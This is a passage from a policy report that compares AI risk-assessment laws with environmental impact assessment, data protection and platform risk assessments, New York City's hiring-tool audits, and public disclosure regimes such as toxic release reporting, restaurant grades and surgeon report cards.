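Agencies now mainly follow their own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. NEPA still requires them to study significant effects, compare alternatives and consult other agencies with relevant expertise. But the duty to circulate a draft and answer opposing views came from the council's regulations, so each agency now largely decides how much the public sees before a decision. Much of NEPA's strength came from regulations and court decisions that a president and a later court were able to reverse.

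### Harm across borders

Because pollution crosses borders, governments have extended the duty to assess environmental impacts to cover harm in other countries. The main treaty, the Espoo Convention of 1991, requires a country planning a project that could cause significant harm across a border to notify its neighbour, assess the effects there and let the people affected comment.

Argentina and Uruguay had not joined the convention when they went to court over a pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on Uruguay's bank of the river between them. Both accepted that Uruguay had to assess the mill's effects before authorising it, but they disagreed about what the assessment had to contain. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that so many countries had accepted environmental impact assessment that general international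 law may now require it where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource such as a river.

The court left the content of the assessment to each state. But a government must take account of the size of the project and the likely harm, carry out the assessment before the project starts, and monitor the effects once the project is running. Argentina argued that Uruguay also had a duty to consult the people affected. The court found no such duty in the documents Argentina cited, though it accepted that Uruguay had consulted people on both sides of the river.

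Uruguay broke its duties to cooperate with Argentina and their joint river commission while planning the mills, but not its duties to protect the environment, according to the court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the court decided that declaring Uruguay at fault was enough. The mill was already operating by then, so the procedural breach had little consequence for Uruguay.

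The same reasoning could support a duty to assess AI risks to other countries, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease could easily cross borders. But the court was writing about industrial activity, and a state could follow its ruling with a very limited assessment.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Researchers have compared the forecasts in environmental impact statements with what happened. A US audit published in 1987 examined 239 forecasts from 29 statements and found that only 30% were clearly close to the outcome. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague, and relatively few were plainly wrong. Poor records of the actual effects made these results less certain.

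In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, Buckley (1991) avoided vague forecasts by selecting only those that gave a testable number. Their average accuracy, meaning how close they came to the actual result rather than the share that proved correct, was 44%, with a standard error of five percentage points. Forecasts that underestimated the harm had an average accuracy of only 33%, compared with 53% for the others.

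In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) collected 865 forecasts from 28 British projects. They could check 488 of these and judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79% of those checked but only 44% of the total. They could not check the other 377, mostly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the answer depended on timing. They found only six effects that nobody had predicted, so the environmental statements were fairly good at identifying what might go wrong.

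The audits used different methods, so their percentages do not show that British forecasters were better than Australian ones. The audits show that a forecaster can avoid being wrong by being vague, much as an AI developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague framework. Later checks would be much more useful if forecasters were asked for numbers, or at least for a result that would prove the forecast wrong.

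Catastrophic risk forecasts would be hard to audit even if they were precise. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a model adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, the chance of no such attack in ten years is about 82%. If the developer had underestimated the risk by a factor of five, the chance would still be about 37%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the forecast was right. Auditors would have to check intermediate claims, such as how often users get past a safeguard.

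### Better projects or longer documents

Supporters of environmental assessment think its main benefit comes before a company files a plan. A company that knows it must publish its project's effects and compare the project with alternatives has a reason to drop the worst options early. The company behind the Fray Bentos mill considered four sites in 2003. It rejected one partly because of its importance for birds and another because it was close to homes and recreation areas.

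Researchers cannot easily measure how common this is, because abandoned plans leave few records. Companies also have ordinary business reasons to avoid bad sites. The pulp company rejected a third location partly because the river ran too low in the dry season and the infrastructure was poor. To isolate the effect of assessment, researchers would need similar projects that did not require it, but NEPA requires it for most major federal projects. The evidence that assessment improves projects therefore consists largely of individual cases like this one and the Methow Valley agreement.

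Some practitioners complained in the 1980s that many impact assessments gave environmental effects only token attention, and that cost and engineering still determined where projects were built.

Critics of NEPA litigation say it delays projects. In the railway case, the U.S. Supreme Court argued that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to take longer and write longer statements, which made projects more expensive and kept some from starting. Project opponents used the Act even against wind and solar farms. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction*, by lawyers who include counsel for a mining association, attributes a 17-year delay at an Alaskan gold mine to NEPA reviews and litigation.

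These are extreme cases that people chose to support an argument, and the review is not always the only cause of a delay. A coal-fired power project at Colstrip, Montana, became a common example because construction began about ten years after the 1973 application. But changes in pollution control technology and electricity demand also delayed it.

The board approved the Utah railway less than two years after the counties applied, but the litigation then lasted almost three and a half years. A 2023 amendment limits most statements to 150 pages and two years, but it does not shorten lawsuits. The page limit excludes appendices, so an agency can still produce thousands of pages of supporting material. Regulations had set a similar page limit by the 1980s, but the railway statement exceeded it many times over.

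Both sides may be right about the effect of the courts. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason both to take its study seriously and to include every detail a judge might ask about. The extra pages protect the agency in court but make the statement harder for the public to use.

### Alternatives, comment and a court

NEPA sets no limit on environmental harm, so its force has depended on procedure. An agency has to compare alternatives, outsiders can comment before the decision, and a court can send an inadequate study back. The AI laws contain few such provisions.

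None of the American state laws requires a developer to compare releasing a model with alternatives such as waiting, giving access only to selected customers or releasing a weaker version. The EU code also lets a company proceed without this comparison if it considers the risk acceptable. A duty to consider alternatives would not require a capability limit, and it would reveal how much safety the developer gave up for an earlier or wider release.

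The laws do not provide for public comment before release either. A long comment period for every model would be hard to fit to the industry's pace, since a two-year review could outlast several generations of models. Public comment on a company's framework would be more practical, since outsiders could respond to a draft at each annual review without delaying a release.

Courts also have a smaller role under the AI laws than under NEPA. A county and several environmental groups could challenge the Utah railway, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's AI law. A judge in a NEPA case can also cancel the government's approval until the agency improves its study. The state AI laws don't require approval of a model, so a judge has none to cancel. The European Commission has a power closer to the NEPA judge's, since it can demand more evidence and restrict a model,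 but it is a regulator, not a court.

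## Risk assessments in data protection, online platforms and hiring

Laws on personal data, online platforms and hiring software are closer precedents for the AI laws than environmental law is, because they require companies to assess digital systems that they build or use. None of them sets a numerical limit on the risk a company may accept.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018. Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Examples include automated profiling that leads to serious decisions about people, large-scale use of health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

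Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which patients will miss appointments. It must describe what data the software will use and for what purpose, and explain why this is necessary and proportionate, for instance why sending everyone text reminders would not be enough. It must assess the risks to patients, such as a leak of their records or worse service for those the software labels unreliable, and explain how it will reduce those risks. It must consult its data protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, ask patients for their views. It must review the assessment when the risk changes.

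If the hospital concludes that the risk would remain high despite its safeguards, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. The American AI laws have no equivalent step.

However, the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, and it can avoid both the delay and the regulator's attention by rating the risk as medium. This incentive to underrate the risk is a milder form of the incentive not to investigate that Coglianese and Lazer describe.

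The GDPR does not generally require organisations to publish their assessments, though regulators encourage them to publish at least a summary. Organisations must send an assessment to the regulator only if Article 36 applies or the regulator asks for it. Researchers therefore have no complete set of assessments to sample from, and much of the evidence on quality and compliance comes from cases that regulators, courts or campaigners brought to light.

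Several of these cases are British, since the UK kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU. In July 2020 the government admitted it had launched England's Covid contact-tracing programme without the required assessment. The next month, under a parallel law for police forces, the Court of Appeal found fault with South Wales Police's assessment of live facial recognition. The assessment had not dealt with the risks of giving officers so much discretion over whom to look for and where.

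In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to children, of My AI, a chatbot already available in its Snapchat app. Snap revised the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. Snap did not have to withdraw the chatbot in the meantime. Regulators and courts can evidently reject a poor assessment without a fixed limit on privacy risk. But these cases came to light because something had gone wrong, so they are not evidence of how good the average assessment is.

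### The largest platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than the GDPR by requiring audits and publication. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessments must cover illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, and harm to children and public health. Article 35 requires the companies to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

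Article 37 makes each company pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has met its duties. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it has not. Under Article 42 the company must publish its assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report.

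Companies publish their risk assessments only after the audit, so the information is old by the time readers see it. *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024) describes how the first companies assessed their risks in 2023 but did not publish the results until late November 2024. It also describes the questions this first round of reports raised about redactions and inconsistent formats. California's transparency reports avoid this delay, though no auditor will have checked them.

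Nineteen services published reports in the first round. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls the reports an important step towards transparency, because major platforms had never reported on their own risks in this way. But the institute found that the assessments and audits largely neglected platform design and contained too little information about the data, metrics and methods behind their conclusions. A platform might report, for example, that it removed a million posts about self-harm. To tell whether this helped, readers would need to know how many teenagers saw such posts before and after, or whether the recommendation software kept showing similar posts to those who had paused on one. Outside researchers could not easily find out, because they lacked access to the platforms' data.

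Auditors had the access that researchers lacked, so their reports could have filled some of these gaps. But an auditor can confirm that a company held the meetings, completed the forms and adopted the measures it listed, without showing that the measures reduced any harm. A positive opinion of that kind is useful, though it covers much less than most readers would want to know.

Later rounds did not solve these problems, according to *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services* (2026), a review by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-liberties group. The review covers reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube produced between 2023 and 2025. It identifies five major gaps and concludes that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form. ECNL concentrated on fundamental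 rights and partly measured the platforms against its own guidance, so a company could object that it failed a test the law does not set. The law's own test is not very clear, however, which weakens that objection.

The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, must publish a report each year on the most prominent risks and on good ways to reduce them. According to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, the first report covered risks including child sexual abuse material, dangerous products such as unsafe toys, and the addictive nature of social media. Such a list helps a platform decide which risks to include in its assessment, but it doesn't set a standard for the platform's evidence. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the report,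 argues that the Board must examine the companies' assessments critically and use the detailed analyses that academics and civil society groups have already written.

Two such groups, Liberties and EPD, compared the first two rounds using benchmarks taken from the act, such as whether a platform treats harm as a result of its own structure or only as misuse by others, and whether anyone could measure the effect of its remedies. Both would be just as useful for assessing an AI developer's report, since a developer can also attribute every risk to malicious users and list safeguards without showing how often they fail.

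The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it has treated a poor risk assessment as a possible breach in its own right. In July 2025 it preliminarily found that the shopping site Temu had misjudged the risk of illegal products because the company had relied on general information about the industry rather than details of its own marketplace. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll could harm users' wellbeing. Companies can contest such findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

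The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading users with verification badges, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data, not for failures in risk assessment. It is easier to prove that an archive lacks required information than that a company thought too little about a risk. The fine could still improve risk assessment indirectly, because researchers need this data to check what platforms write about themselves.

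### The UK regulator's review

Britain's Online Safety Act relies more on a regulator that reads the assessments. Online services must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content, and another of content harmful to children if children are likely to use the service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has set out a four-step method and record-keeping guidance to support the duty, according to its *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025). A company must consider 17 kinds of priority illegal content separately and give each a risk level.

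In 2025 Ofcom requested 104 risk assessment records, 72 on illegal content and 32 on children, and read more than 10,000 pages. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports "notable issues" in how companies assessed risks and kept records. According to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a briefing by the law firm Katten, almost all companies delivered their records on time, and most identified the risk factors that Ofcom expected. But many did not show that they had assessed all 17 kinds of content, and 69 of the 104 records did not name a person responsible for the assessment. Few companies used the risk factors they had identified to work out how their own design made harm more likely. Companies gave little evidence that their safeguards worked, and some assumed that people would use the service as intended.

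A company's risk level helps determine which of Ofcom's recommended safety measures it should adopt. A company that rates itself high-risk may have to spend more, which gives it a reason to choose a lower rating. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, thinks this is happening. It points out in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) that no platform rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and that one major platform claimed to be low-risk for every harm it analysed.

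An Ofcom survey published in October 2026 casts doubt on such ratings. Nation.Cymru's *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* reports that among children aged 11 to 17, 14% said they had come across suicide or self-harm content in the previous four weeks, and 23% had seen eating disorder content. Those figures combine many services, so they do not prove that any one platform chose the wrong level. Still, it would be odd for children to see this content so often if no single service were at high risk of showing it.

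A regulator can get a company to redo its risk assessment by challenging the ratings, as Ofcom did with Snapchat. Ofcom thought Snap had not assigned a risk level to every kind of priority illegal content and had set some levels too low. Snap's revised record did not resolve these concerns, so Ofcom began to consider enforcement and gave the company a last chance to avoid a formal investigation. Snap then reassessed its risk levels for all the harms it had identified and submitted the new version on 1 December 2025. Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances to address concerns* (2026) describes the change as significant and meaningful but takes no view on whether the new assessment complies with the act.

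Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026) explains that the new ratings require Snap to introduce a broad range of safety measures to match the risks it has acknowledged. Ofcom had told ten other platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them revised their assessments or supplied more information, but only Snapchat went through this final stage. The Molly Rose Foundation objects that Ofcom asked just five platforms to reconsider their risk levels and so tacitly accepted most of the others. Ofcom punished the message board 4chan more severely, in a decision that included a finding that the site had no suitable and sufficient assessment of illegal content, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* reports.

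It is harder to show that any of this has protected children. Ofcom found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months after the child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* adds that the review did not cover the period from spring 2026, when Ofcom put more pressure on the largest platforms, and that harmful content fell on some services, including YouTube and Facebook. The survey also measures the effect of all the child safety duties together, so it cannot isolate the effect of risk assessments. A company may have assessed its risks well and then done little about them, or introduced good measures that needed more than nine months to work.

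In the first year, these assessments went to Ofcom, not the public. The largest services had to publish summaries by November 2026, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*. An American state that copied this duty would face the free-speech objections that stopped California's reports on risks to children.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, relies much more on publication. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates in the city that they use the tools.

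The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators take a ratio below 0.8 to suggest discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

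Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

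The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have sent its notices by email, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law. The city's definition covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, needs an audit. If another employer uses the same software but gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, it does not need one. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

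Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that company's behaviour, but applicants benefited only if its recruiters were less biased than the software.

The AI laws leave less room for this because their coverage thresholds do not depend on how much a model influences a decision.

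The results employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that figure. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. This can be rational because the city's highest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination claim.

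An impact ratio may also look acceptable only because data are missing. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex and that the tool rejected all of them. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If they were all men, the ratio would rise to 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and concluded that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

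The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's first two years of enforcing the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of them never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports these findings and adds that the department had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

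The 17 potential problems were in public documents, so the city had the information it needed but lacked the procedures or expertise to use it. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

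### Paperwork and what it is good for

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst predicted much of this in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Like Coglianese and Lazer, he thinks companies' superior knowledge makes some discretion unavoidable. Each company then interprets the duty according to its usual priorities, because its lawyers want to avoid creating evidence of liability and its managers want to release products. Selbst draws on research into how American employers responded to civil rights law. They often set up policies and offices that looked like compliance, whether or not these reduced discrimination, and judges sometimes accepted them as proof of fair treatment.

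This can happen even when a company acts in good faith. An engineer who raises an unusual risk creates work for colleagues and a difficult document for the lawyers, so it is easier to fill in last year's form. The duty may also become so routine that few people need to think about it. The Molly Rose Foundation complains that Ofcom was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments, as long as the result was suitable and sufficient.

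Selbst still favours impact assessments. He distinguishes two aims: making companies consider and reduce harm early, and producing records that officials can use to hold companies to account and write better rules. He thinks companies' incentives will frustrate the first aim in the short term, but the second can succeed even if compliance is incomplete. Over time, the staff who carry out the assessments may also gain expertise and influence, and good practice may spread through the industry.

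The evidence supports his argument about documents more than his hope for a change of culture. Ofcom used the first year's assessments to publish examples of good practice and tell individual companies where they fell short. Researchers could follow five platforms through three rounds under the DSA because the reports were public. The weaknesses they found are specific enough for a regulator to correct.

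Officials can learn from documents only if the documents are preserved and outsiders can find them. New York City has no central collection of bias audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old one, and Gerchick and colleagues had to exclude one report because it disappeared before they had saved it properly. They recommend a public repository, a standard format and a duty to preserve old audits. California's AI law also requires developers to publish on their own websites, so a state archive would be cheap to add.

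Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament in October 2026, "We do not see a safety culture from these large social media companies." The British duties were then less than two years old, and Selbst expected any change in company culture to be gradual.

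## Public disclosure of pollution, food hygiene and financial risk

Britain's online safety law has companies send their risk assessments to a regulator, which can demand better ones. Several older American laws rely on the public to respond instead. A factory must report its toxic releases and a restaurant must display its hygiene grade, but the duty to disclose sets no limit on pollution or dirt. Economists have studied these laws for decades, often by comparing places or companies with and without a duty to publish.

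### From publication to a change in behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) uses the term "action cycle" for the process by which disclosure changes a company's behaviour. A company publishes information about a risk. Readers understand it and change what they buy, where they invest or which projects they support. The company notices their response, works out the reason for it, and changes its conduct in a way that reduces the harm.

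The cycle can fail at any of these points. US employers must keep a data sheet on each hazardous chemical their staff handle, but workers in one study understood only about 60% of the contents. Workers who do understand may have no other job to go to. A cereal maker whose sales fall may blame a rival's advertising rather than the sugar figure on its own label. Shoppers may switch to low-fat biscuits and then eat more of them, which defeats the purpose of the label. Large employers must give 60 days' notice before they close a plant, but by then they have usually made a final decision.

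Fung and colleagues compared the effectiveness of eight US disclosure policies. They judged corporate financial reporting, restaurant grades in Los Angeles and mortgage lending data highly effective. They judged nutrition labels, toxic release reports and workplace chemical sheets moderately effective, and report cards on heart surgery and notices of plant closures ineffective. They concluded that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions that readers and companies already make. A diner, for example, sees a letter grade at the door while choosing where to eat.

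Disclosure can influence companies even if ordinary customers don't read it, as the mortgage data show. Banks must report their home loans by applicants' race, gender and income. Community groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks. Because regulators consider a bank's lending record when it asks to merge with another, banks planning mergers had a strong reason to respond. Lending to minority borrowers grew quickly in the 1990s, but low interest rates and a strong economy also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from disclosure.

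### Toxic releases

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986. Manufacturing plants that release more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report the quantity each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

The first figures came out in June 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) tested whether journalists and investors learned anything new from them. He compared the share prices of reporting companies with the prices expected from movements in the whole market. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day of publication, and journalists were more likely to write about those with higher figures. Investors had evidently learned something, but the fall in share prices does not show that any factory later polluted less.

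Some large companies soon announced plans to cut their toxic releases by as much as 90%. Some executives said that having to sign the reports made them pay attention to their company's total pollution for the first time. By the EPA's count, releases fell by about 43% over the first eleven years.

It is unclear how much of this fall came from publication. Nobody systematically recorded toxic releases before the inventory, so researchers cannot compare the trend before and after. Congress and regulators also tightened other pollution rules, partly because of what the inventory revealed. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a Census Bureau working paper on oil refineries, points out that the existing evidence came mainly from share prices.

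*Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) provides more direct evidence. Among 25,523 plants studied from 1998 to 2009, those with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and tended to emit less. This is consistent with companies cutting pollution to avoid bad publicity, though places with many newspapers may also differ in other ways.

Few other readers made lasting use of the figures. According to Fung and colleagues, most home buyers, job seekers and investors ignored them, and the effects on house prices were small or confined to expensive homes and those very close to a plant. Members of Congress and regulators responded the most. They had wanted stricter controls for years and now had data to support their case.

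The figures also have serious weaknesses. Companies estimate and report their own releases, and researchers found inaccuracies in the reports on lead and nitric acid, as well as "paper reductions" that companies achieved by changing a definition or estimation method. Even an accurate figure can mislead, because the inventory measures releases in pounds, regardless of toxicity. If a factory replaces releases of 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 1,000 pounds of one that is 50 times as toxic, its reported releases fall by 90%, but the total hazard is five times as great. Journalists often ranked the "worst" polluters by weight, which encouraged companies to reduce weight instead of harm.

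### Drinking water

The evidence on drinking water is stronger. Since the late 1990s, US suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that requiring larger suppliers to mail the reports directly to customers reduced their total violations by 30–44%. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that Fung and colleagues founded, reports that severe health violations fell by 40–57%.

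Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. The smallest suppliers, with up to 500 customers, had to provide a report only on request. Larger ones had to publish it in a local newspaper, those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to put it online. The researchers could therefore match similar suppliers with different duties and compare how their records changed.

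Suppose violations fell from 30 to 18 per 100 suppliers among those that had to publish, and from 30 to 28 among similar suppliers that did not. The second group suggests that violations would have fallen by two anyway, so the estimated effect of publication is a fall of ten, or a third of the original level. Baker and colleagues also found a fall of 33%, which lasted for at least the four years they studied.

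Baker and colleagues think suppliers most likely improved because they learned from measuring and reporting their own performance, though the study had no data on what happened inside each company. If so, disclosure worked mainly by making managers notice a problem. Pressure from customers probably did not cause the improvement. Nearly all suppliers are local monopolies, and households drink only a small part of the water they buy. The effect also did not vary with customers' income or politics, as it might have if wealthier or better-organised communities had complained more.

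These figures are also incomplete. A government audit estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the EPA. Earlier research found that some suppliers chose when or how to take samples to avoid detecting a violation.

More important for AI, the water suppliers were reporting violations of existing rules. Each health violation meant that a contaminant had exceeded a legal maximum or that a supplier had not followed a required treatment method. Managers therefore knew what counted as failure and usually how to correct it. The water studies show that publication can make companies obey a limit more often, but they are weaker evidence that publication would work without a limit.

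### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants, and within two months it began issuing grade cards for them to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
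- Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before.
- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

The last finding became one of the best-known results in disclosure research. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and Fung and colleagues treated Los Angeles as a model.

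*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) offers a different explanation for the fall in illness. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. The later study used hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964. These longer records showed that illness was already falling before the grades appeared. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch.

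Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell 41% in 1998, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people. The rate in Los Angeles fell about 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found much the same apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still stands out when compared with central and northern California. They accept that it is not significant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because the decline began before the grades were introduced and was at least as steep in a county without them.

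Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so diners may well have responded to the grades. But it is less certain that kitchens became cleaner without the hospital result, which Jin and Leslie had used to rule out that inspectors had simply become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project also cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

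Later work in San Francisco supports the view that diners react to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing the scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another.

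### Surgeons' report cards

Publication can also make people worse off if companies or professionals improve their figures in the wrong way. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992.

A surgeon can lower a death rate by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, it falls to 1%, although nobody is any safer. The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons knew more about their patients than was in the states' data.

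*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this by following all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had an operation. Studies of surgery patients alone miss those whom surgeons turned away. The paper compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states.

After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery patients were about 4–5% less ill, measured by previous hospital use, than the trend elsewhere would predict. The average illness of heart attack patients did not fall in the same way, which suggests that surgeons had become more selective. Operations increased, but only among healthier patients. For sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and hospital costs also rose. In an earlier survey cited by Dranove and colleagues,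 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

The report cards had some benefits. Patients ended up in hospitals better suited to their needs, and the sickest heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. Other studies found that death rates in New York fell after publication began, but most looked only at people who had the operation, so they could have missed the harm to those who did not. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short term, and left open whether hospitals would improve in the long term.

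### Risk factors in securities filings

The closest American precedent for a published account of possible catastrophe may be the risk-factor section of a company's annual report. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to describe the most significant factors that make an investment in them risky. Companies describe these risks mostly in words and do not have to estimate their probability. A chip maker might warn that an earthquake could close the single factory it depends on and that no other supplier could replace the factory's output.

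Investors treat these passages as informative. *Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps* (2017) finds that the price of insuring lenders against a company's default fell significantly after companies began to publish risk factors, apparently because investors were less uncertain about the risks. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* finds that the extra amount investors pay for protection against swings in a share price was lower where companies had made larger changes to individual risk factors. Companies that face greater risks also tend to write more about them.

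Yet a study of 50 large companies, described in Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, found that their risk factor disclosures were typically vague, repetitive and generic. Both findings can be true if investors learn from the few sentences that change from one year to the next and skip the rest.

Companies use standard wording partly because of the law. A company can lose a lawsuit over a hopeful forecast that turns out to be wrong, but a 1995 statute protects forecasts that come with "meaningful" warnings, so lawyers have a reason to list every conceivable danger. Courts are not supposed to reward this, and Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* explains that warnings which would apply to any company do not give investors adequate notice. But in practice, judges and SEC staff have been less likely to object to longer, more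 standardised risk factors.

*Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) suggests another motive for using standard wording. Companies selling shares for the first time keep using it even though it can cost them money and attract lawsuits. The most likely explanation is that it lets them hide sensitive information or avoid investigating it, and that some are willing to pay for this.

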